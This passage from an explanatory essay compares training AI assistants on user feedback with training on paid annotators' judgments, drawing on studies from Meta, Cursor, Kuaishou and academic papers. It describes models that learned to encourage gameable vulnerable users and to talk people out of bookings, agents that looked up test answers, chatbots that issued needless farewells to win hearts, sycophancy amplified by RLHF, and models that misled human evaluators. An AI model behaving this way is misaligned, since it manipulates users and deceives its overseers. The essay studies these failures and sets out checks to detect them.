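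In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest would mark it down. Even when gameable users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 people rate the assistant +1 or −1, and 20 of them are gameable:

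- Sound advice for everyone earns 980 − 20 = 960.
- Harmful encouragement for everyone earns 20 − 980 = −960.
- Encouragement for the 20 and sound advice for the rest earns 1,000.

The third policy is only 4% better than the first, but training will produce it if the conversations reveal which users are gameable. In the main experiment, the background given for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot still targeted them when Williams and colleagues removed that hint.

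The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem. Even without the safety data, the tests often barely detected the harm, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

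The researchers also had another model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, screening stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model again learned a subtler tactic. It talked people out of booking, which the screening model often failed to recognise as harmful.

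Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its thoughts before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if the simulation is unrealistic for most people, because a small susceptible minority is enough to produce the effect. The mechanism does work with a small minority, but the experiment can't show how common such users are or how they would rate. Its simulated susceptible users gave ratings far more consistently than real people do. In a real product, a million conversations might include 20,000 with susceptible users. If people rate 1% of conversations, those 20,000 would yield about 200 ratings, some of them accidental. Training might still pick up the pattern,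 but more slowly and less reliably. Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic, because its users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful action.

*PRISM-X* (2026) later compared simulated users with real ones by measuring sycophancy on both sides of their conversations with AI models. The model was more sycophantic than the real people, but less sycophantic than language models playing the user, from the simulated user's first reply onwards. The two sides also influenced each other differently in simulated conversations, where a more sycophantic message from the user tended to make the model less sycophantic. Simulated conversations may therefore drift further from real ones the longer they last, and simulated approval seems a poor guide to how much real people would reward flattery. However, *PRISM-X* measured sycophancy in what users write, while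 Williams and colleagues' results depend on how users rate.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) studies ratings from real people, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, and the others were told to put accuracy above agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree and validate even at the expense of the facts. On a test in which a simulated user keeps pushing a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the version that put accuracy first, 59.6% for the one with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback from one on emails they had written.

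People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version with no instructions. But neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the version with no instructions. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences. The instruction to prioritise accuracy may also have made the model sound colder, so people may have been partly rating its manner. The version people used did not significantly affect the quality of their final emails or how often they changed their opinions.

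Training on ratings like these would push a model away from the version that best held on to correct answers, but would do little to make it more sycophantic than it already was, at least with the average participant. This effect is milder than the one in the simulations, though an average over 50 people would hide a susceptible 2%, which is only one person.

Researchers also disagree on whether training on feedback makes models more sycophantic in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to a common measure, how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, which doesn't separate how strongly the objection pushes the model from how firmly the model held its answer. If an objection always divides the odds of the original answer by 2.7, a model that gave the answer a probability of 55% drops to 31% and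 switches, while one that gave it 90% drops to 77% and doesn't. The second model looks less sycophantic, although the objection pushed both equally hard. The paper finds that the later stages of training change how firmly models hold their answers far more than how strongly objections push them.

### What real users expose and what they can't see

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, because every step from collecting data to calculating rewards can contain a gap. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and complain if the cheating stops them, so Jackson and colleagues see each attempt as a kind of bug report.

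Cursor's experience supports the first half of this. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes agents that looked for the solution to their task in a project's history or in online copies of public tests. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking on the synthetic tasks it used to train Composer 2.5. No user was waiting for the result, so Cursor had to find these tricks itself.

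The second half depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves. In both of Composer's failures, the reward didn't capture this. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but the training data didn't include those cases. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring the agent. A single clarifying question can seem sensible to the person who gets it, and the pattern was visible only in the falling editing rate.

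Some failures never produce a complaint because the user doesn't know about them. In the failed refunds described earlier, simulated customers thanked the agent. A programmer may keep code with a security hole for months. Someone who gets advice that omits an important warning can't object to the omission, and people rarely find out that a better answer was possible.

Real users' ratings of Claude suggest that feedback depends heavily on whether people notice a problem. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief with the assistant's encouragement got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average for conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments against their own values. Those users often expressed regret, whereas most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them.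 Both kinds of conversation were very rare, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so it may have reflected something else in it.

Training doesn't necessarily amplify that preference. Sharma and colleagues also generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, then used a reward model to select the best. Selecting from more answers didn't much change how often the chosen answer was harmful. But Anthropic had trained that reward model to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result doesn't show what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would do.

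Feedback from real users protects well against failures that quickly get in their way, such as code that won't run. More feedback from the same users doesn't help with failures they can't see, so the designer needs other evidence for those.

### Checks for avoidance and manipulation

The easiest check is to count the cases left out of the training data and record why each was dropped. Suppose that the old version of an agent loses 2% of its cases to invalid tool calls and averages a reward of 0.46 on the rest, while the new one loses 6% and averages 0.50. The new version looks better, but if every dropped case counts as −1, the old version scores 0.43 and the new one 0.41. The true difference probably lies between these two results. When the two comparisons rank the versions differently, the designer should read a sample of the dropped cases before releasing the new version. A rise in dropped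 cases is especially suspicious if it is concentrated on hard tasks.

Designers should also track how often the system takes each kind of action, including edits, questions, refusals, and each type of tool call. Cursor caught the needless questions this way. A change in the rate doesn't prove there is a problem, since a better agent might ask more questions. To find out, a designer can write test requests that vary ambiguity and difficulty separately. The agent should ask more questions when a request is ambiguous. If it also asks more when a request is clear but hard to carry out, it is probably avoiding the work. Cursor has one evaluation of how its model handles ambiguous prompts. Robinson describes others that test when an agent should push back or ask, and when it should trust a user who has confirmed a decision.

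Averages over all users can hide targeted behaviour, so the next step is to compare groups of users. Williams and colleagues gave their model conversations that differed only in the user's described character, and the replies differed sharply. A developer can run the same test by varying the user's age, expertise, loneliness or political views. The test conversations should resemble those used in training, because general benchmarks may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

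Random inspection needs large samples. If a model treats 2% of users badly in one conversation out of ten, the behaviour appears in 0.2% of conversations. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of it, and needs to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The groups at risk can be even smaller. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this would be about 560,000 people. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such users.

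Finally, the designer needs at least one measure that plays no part in training. The best measures check the outcome directly, for example by confirming that the airline has a record of the booking or that the code passes tests the agent never saw. Cursor's private benchmark comes mostly from its own codebase, which Robinson says the company keeps out of training. Where the outcome can't be checked directly, surveying users some weeks later can reveal regret that an immediate rating misses.

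A measure becomes less independent once a company uses it to choose between versions of a system. If 20 versions are equally good and the measurement error is typically one point, the winner will appear about 1.9 points better than average by luck alone. If the measure rewards flattery, selection will favour more flattering versions even when none of them was trained on that measure. Measuring the winner again removes the effect of luck, but detecting the flattery requires a different kind of measure.

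Someone also needs the authority to act on the result. Since the April update, OpenAI has committed to blocking a release over deception or personality problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

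## User feedback compared with feedback from paid annotators

Annotators paid to look for mistakes can catch failures that users miss. They can run the code or look up the medical claim before any user sees the answer. Sharma and colleagues note that developers historically relied mainly on human feedback to turn a language model into an assistant. Developers now also use synthetic data based on written principles, but human feedback remains central. Annotators' judgments avoid the worst problems of user feedback but have other problems.

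### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads a request and two answers to it, then picks the better one under the company's guidelines. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians, turns the gap between the scores into a prediction of the annotator's choice:

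P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Rendle and colleagues' recommender ranks purchases with the same formula.

Suppose the request is to shorten an email, and the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.8. The gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance that the annotator prefers A. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.60 = 0.51, and training raises A's score and lowers B's, with a gradient of size 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 on each score. One large step might move the scores to 1.4 and 0.6, raising the predicted chance to 69%. If the annotator picks B instead, the loss is 0.91 and the gradient has size 0.60, because the model gave B a lower probability. When three in four annotators prefer A, the gap settles at log 3, or about 1.1.

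The developer then trains the assistant against the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write this stage as maximising

average score − drift ÷ *k*

where drift measures how far the assistant has moved from the model it started as, and *k* sets how hard training pursues the score. The ideal result multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(*k* × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a gap of 1.1, two answers that began at 50% each end at 75% and 25% when *k* is 1, and at 90% and 10% when *k* is 2. Strong training can therefore make the assistant much more one-sided than the annotators were.

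### What comparisons solve, and what they leave out

Asking annotators to compare replies avoids the problem of missing feedback. In the copying example, casual replies looked bad because satisfied people rarely copied them. An annotator who has to choose between two casual replies to the same message gives feedback on both, even if users rarely react to such replies. Each choice produces a winner and a loser, so the designer gets as many negative examples as positive ones and doesn't need propensities.

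However, the answer that loses a comparison may still be good. Adding 10 to both answers' scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether either answer was good enough to send. A user's thumbs-down is rarer and noisier, but it is a complaint about the answer itself.

Requiring annotators to choose doesn't guarantee that they have a firm opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, though the numbers are too small to be sure of that difference. Annotators could also answer "about the same", which is sensible because forcing a choice between equal answers only adds noise. The researchers discarded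 151 of 972 judgments for reasons such as failed attention checks, which can bring back a little selection bias if people lose concentration on particular kinds of request.

A larger problem with paid annotators is that they don't know the user's purpose. Someone who asks for a cover letter may badly want the job or may only need to show that they applied, and an annotator has to guess which. The annotator also doesn't send the letter, so they don't learn whether it leads to an interview. Annotators carefully compare two answers side by side, whereas the user reads one, perhaps on a phone while doing something else.

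Annotators often misread a writer's emotions, even when they can see what the person wrote. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels for online posts with the emotions that the writers reported. With emotions grouped into broad categories, the typical annotator identified 60% of the reported emotions when the annotator and writer were demographically similar, and 56% otherwise. An annotator judging whether a user was satisfied with an answer has to make a similar inference, though satisfaction isn't the same as emotion.

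Some projects try to make paid annotation more personal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recruited 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and told them to follow their own preferences instead of an outside standard. After judging answers to set requests, they wrote their own requests and judged the answers to those. This makes annotators more like users, although they may not have needed to make those requests outside the paid task.

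### The two sources side by side

| | Users | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Real requests, but only answers the company has released | Any request, including rare and dangerous ones, and unreleased models |
| Cost | Almost nothing per reaction, given enough traffic | Hourly pay for every judgment |
| Expertise | They know what they wanted, but often can't check the facts | The company can hire specialists, who have to guess what the user wanted |
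| Delay | Seconds for a click, months for some consequences | Days or weeks, but possible before release |
| Selection | People decide whether to respond | The company decides who judges, and what |
| Manipulation | Anyone with an account can send false signals | The company can screen people, but its guidelines can build in its own preferences |

Annotators on the five-country project earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a comparison takes five minutes, 100,000 comparisons at those rates cost between $233,000 and $750,000. The project's first round lasted nearly four weeks, while Cursor can collect user feedback and retrain its coding agent in five hours.

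User feedback is cheap only for a company with heavy traffic. If users react to one message in 1,000, collecting 100,000 reactions takes 100 million messages. Rare signals are also easy to distort. If a million messages draw 1,000 genuine reactions, 100 fake accounts could double the total by leaving ten reactions each. A careless paid annotator, by contrast, does limited damage in a large pool, and the company knows who that annotator is.

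### Meta's love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest public test of training a chat assistant on user reactions, which was done at Meta. The test used the heart reactions that people can add to a Meta AI chatbot reply by pressing and holding the reply. About 0.1% of replies get one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Thumbs-up had a weaker link to retention, and thumbs-down was linked to lower retention. The researchers controlled for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like a product may both leave hearts and return. However, the Meta team behind the Instagram and WhatsApp chat characters found hearts too unreliable to keep.

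Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They labelled replies with a heart 1 and all others 0. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of the million replies would have a heart, so they raised the share to 10%. This inflates the model's predictions but doesn't change their order. A reply that scores 50% has a true chance of about 0.9% of getting a heart.

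To check the reward model, the researchers used it to score ten chatbot versions' replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when it went live. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is still strong. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so the result couldn't show whether the predictions would hold for a chatbot that had learned to exploit them.

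The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' comparisons. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
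| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted score for hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well beyond chance (the margin runs from 19% to 37%), while the 9.7% gain could be as small as 1%. Predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, which is consistent with the live results, so the reward model was still predicting hearts reasonably well after a model was trained against it. But even the larger gain amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million replies, and it doesn't directly measure what people thought of the other replies.

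Han and colleagues put the loss in helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because scores from comparisons have no natural zero. It is more useful to convert the score gaps into preference rates with the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer to that of the version trained most strongly to earn hearts about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%, so the losses are modest. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at either weight.

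Training on hearts mainly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

The farewells were clearly reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts began to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye then and after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Each reward had its own training prompts, so the helpfulness reward couldn't penalize needless farewells on the prompts used for hearts.

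### What labelling silence as 0 implies

In Meta's training data, a reply that annoyed someone and a reply that someone liked without reacting both got a 0. If 70% of people were satisfied, about 630,000 of the 900,000 zeros were good replies. The reward model therefore learned to predict satisfaction multiplied by the chance of leaving a heart. ImplicitRM tries to separate these two factors.

For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score. Anything in a reply that made a heart more likely therefore affected training, but it didn't matter that people leave more hearts in some kinds of conversation than in others. Suppose a plain reply satisfies 70% of people, and 0.1% of those leave a heart, while a worse reply with a warm farewell satisfies 40%, and 0.2% of those leave one. The plain reply gets hearts from 0.07% of people and the worse one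 from 0.08%, so training favours the worse one.

Correct refusals also score poorly, since people rarely leave a heart when the chatbot turns them down. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

They also tested whether single labelled answers can replace comparisons. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. This is encouraging for thumbs ratings, but every 0 in the test was an answer that an annotator had rejected, so the test doesn't support treating a user's silence as rejection.

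### Direct signals against a reward model at Kuaishou

Video recommendation allows a different comparison, because the service can observe how people react to nearly everything it shows. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that Kuaishou trained in three ways: with a reward model, directly with users' reactions, and with both.

For the direct reward, the engineers compared how long a person watched a video with how long the same person had watched others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of each training batch on this measure scored +1. Videos that drew explicit negative feedback, such as a dislike, scored −1, and they dropped the rest. Unlike Meta's labels, this method doesn't count an unremarkable view as evidence for or against a video. They also reduced the push against a disliked video as its probability fell, for the reasons that apply to any training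 on negative examples.

The table gives changes on the main Kuaishou app relative to the previous recommender.

| | Reward model | Direct signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Shares | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Direct signals did slightly better on time in the app and much worse on everything else. The engineers explain that the reward model combined several goals, while the direct reward came mainly from watch time. Each method improved what it rewarded, so the test doesn't show whether real reactions are better than predicted ones. It also involved no annotators. All three versions had a new design, which accounts for some of their gains over the old recommender.

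The experiment provides evidence that on-policy data helps. Comments fell by 5.0% when the engineers trained on reactions to the older system's recommendations, but rose by 6.4% when they included reactions to the new recommender's choices.

The report argues that real user feedback avoids reward hacking because it uses no reward model. That removes one source of error, but watch time is still only a proxy for satisfaction, and a poor one on Kuaishou. When the new recommender handled all the traffic in a test group, views of videos with little history fell by 45% on the main app. A reward for each viewing creates no incentive to protect new videos.

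### Both users and annotators favour agreement

Using paid annotators instead of users doesn't remove the bias towards flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

A slight preference among annotators can make an assistant much more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and 60% of annotators prefer the answer that agrees. The fitted reward gap between the two answers is log 1.5, or about 0.41. By the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, the share of answers that agree rises to 39% when *k* is 1, 76% when *k* is 5 and 96% when *k* is 10.

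Shapira and colleagues also prove that training on a reward that favours correction on average can still increase agreement. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while one in 100 agreeing answers scores 5 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.05. Mild training reduces agreement slightly, but stronger training (*k* = 2) raises it from 30% to 93% because the rare high-scoring answers dominate. A designer who checks only average scores would miss this. They propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that keeps agreement from rising above its original level.

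Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments on how people rate such answers (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. One of these also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of replies that took the participant's side.

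| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality rating (points out of 7) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning (points out of 7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

These participants had to rate what they saw, so differences in who chose to respond can't explain the preference. The effect also held when people discussed their own conflicts, which is much closer to ordinary use than an annotator's task.

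The design exaggerates the appeal of flattery in one respect, because the alternative was a disapproving reply. Part of the difference may be that people dislike being told off. When Naveed and Fain included an assistant with no special instructions, the flattering versions scored no better. Average satisfaction was 4.41 out of 5 for this ordinary assistant and 3.76 for the one told to put accuracy first. But the ordinary assistant was already agreeable. On one test where 50% would be neutral, its answer matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, so more flattery may have had little to add. Some people may also dislike becoming less sure of their opinion, which happened in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one.

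*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) helps reconcile the two results. People found replies warmest when they offered support with some balance and analysis. In most conditions, perceived warmth fell once replies became openly sycophantic. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants distrusted an assistant that always agreed, and one compared it to a "yes man". These studies suggest that people lower their ratings for criticism more reliably than they raise them for extravagant praise. Training on these ratings would tend to produce an assistant that rarely objects, which is harder to notice than one that praises users excessively.

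Ratings from ordinary use are consistent with this. Among more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations received higher approval across subject areas. They suggest that immediate ratings may miss harm that people would later regret, or that people may really want to hand such decisions over. More ratings of the same kind could not distinguish between these explanations, but a follow-up survey could help.

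Warning people that an AI is sycophantic doesn't reduce its influence on them, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). A designer who added such a label might see ratings of flattery change and wrongly conclude that people were now protected.

### Approval of work that the judge can't check

Annotators and users also approve of mistakes they can't see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined this in question answering and programming. After the usual training on an imperfect reward, models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their output was wrong. The researchers also trained models only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed every test. This raised correctness, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong work grew much less than under the usual reward.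 In question answering, correct answers often came with unconvincing explanations, so evaluators marked them "unsure".

Users do no better than paid annotators when they lack the relevant knowledge. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) studied novices solving complex problems with chatbots that either confirmed their misconceptions or corrected them. People did better work with the chatbot that corrected them, but rated both equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. About 71% didn't notice the sycophancy.

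Hiring more annotators doesn't help if most of them miss the same flaw. If 70% overlook it, adding a thousand more only gives a more precise estimate of that 70%. A company can instead give annotators tests to run, sources to consult and more time. Having a specialist paid $90 an hour spend an hour on each of 1,000 answers costs $90,000, which is affordable for a sample but not for every answer in a training run. Users can't be asked to do this work, but they may find out later whether the code failed or the advice was wrong.

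### Combining the two

User feedback is most valuable on questions only the user can answer, such as whether a letter sounded like them, whether an answer fitted their situation, or whether they still use a piece of code a week later. It also covers new kinds of requests that nobody thought to give to annotators. Annotators with enough expertise and time are better placed to judge facts, safety and whether a refusal was right. They can also examine failures that would be too dangerous to discover by releasing the model.

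Meta added the reward for predicted hearts to the reward for helpfulness. This is simple, but it lets an unhelpful answer score well if users are likely to heart it. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. A farewell could then earn a reward for hearts at the end of a conversation, where annotators would accept it, but not in the middle.

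Disagreements between the two are especially informative. The designer can ask a random sample of users whether an answer satisfied them, then have annotators judge the same answers. Suppose that 1,000 answers divide like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Annotator approves | Annotator finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **User satisfied** | 640 | 90 |
| **User dissatisfied** | 110 | 160 |

Of the 730 answers that satisfied users, 90 had a fault, so rewarding satisfaction alone would reinforce a faulty answer about one time in eight. Specialists can look for flattery and hidden mistakes among those 90. Training should keep the correct refusals among the 110 answers that only the annotator approved, but not the answers that missed the user's purpose. Specialists can concentrate on these 200 disagreements instead of reading all 1,000 answers.

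Annotators will judge more fairly if they see the whole conversation, with the user's permission, and try to judge it from the user's point of view. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) similarly asked outsiders to rate conversations as if they had been the users, and collected the users' own ratings for comparison. Annotators should give a first judgment before seeing how the user reacted, because a reply like "thanks, perfect" may lead them to overlook a mistake.
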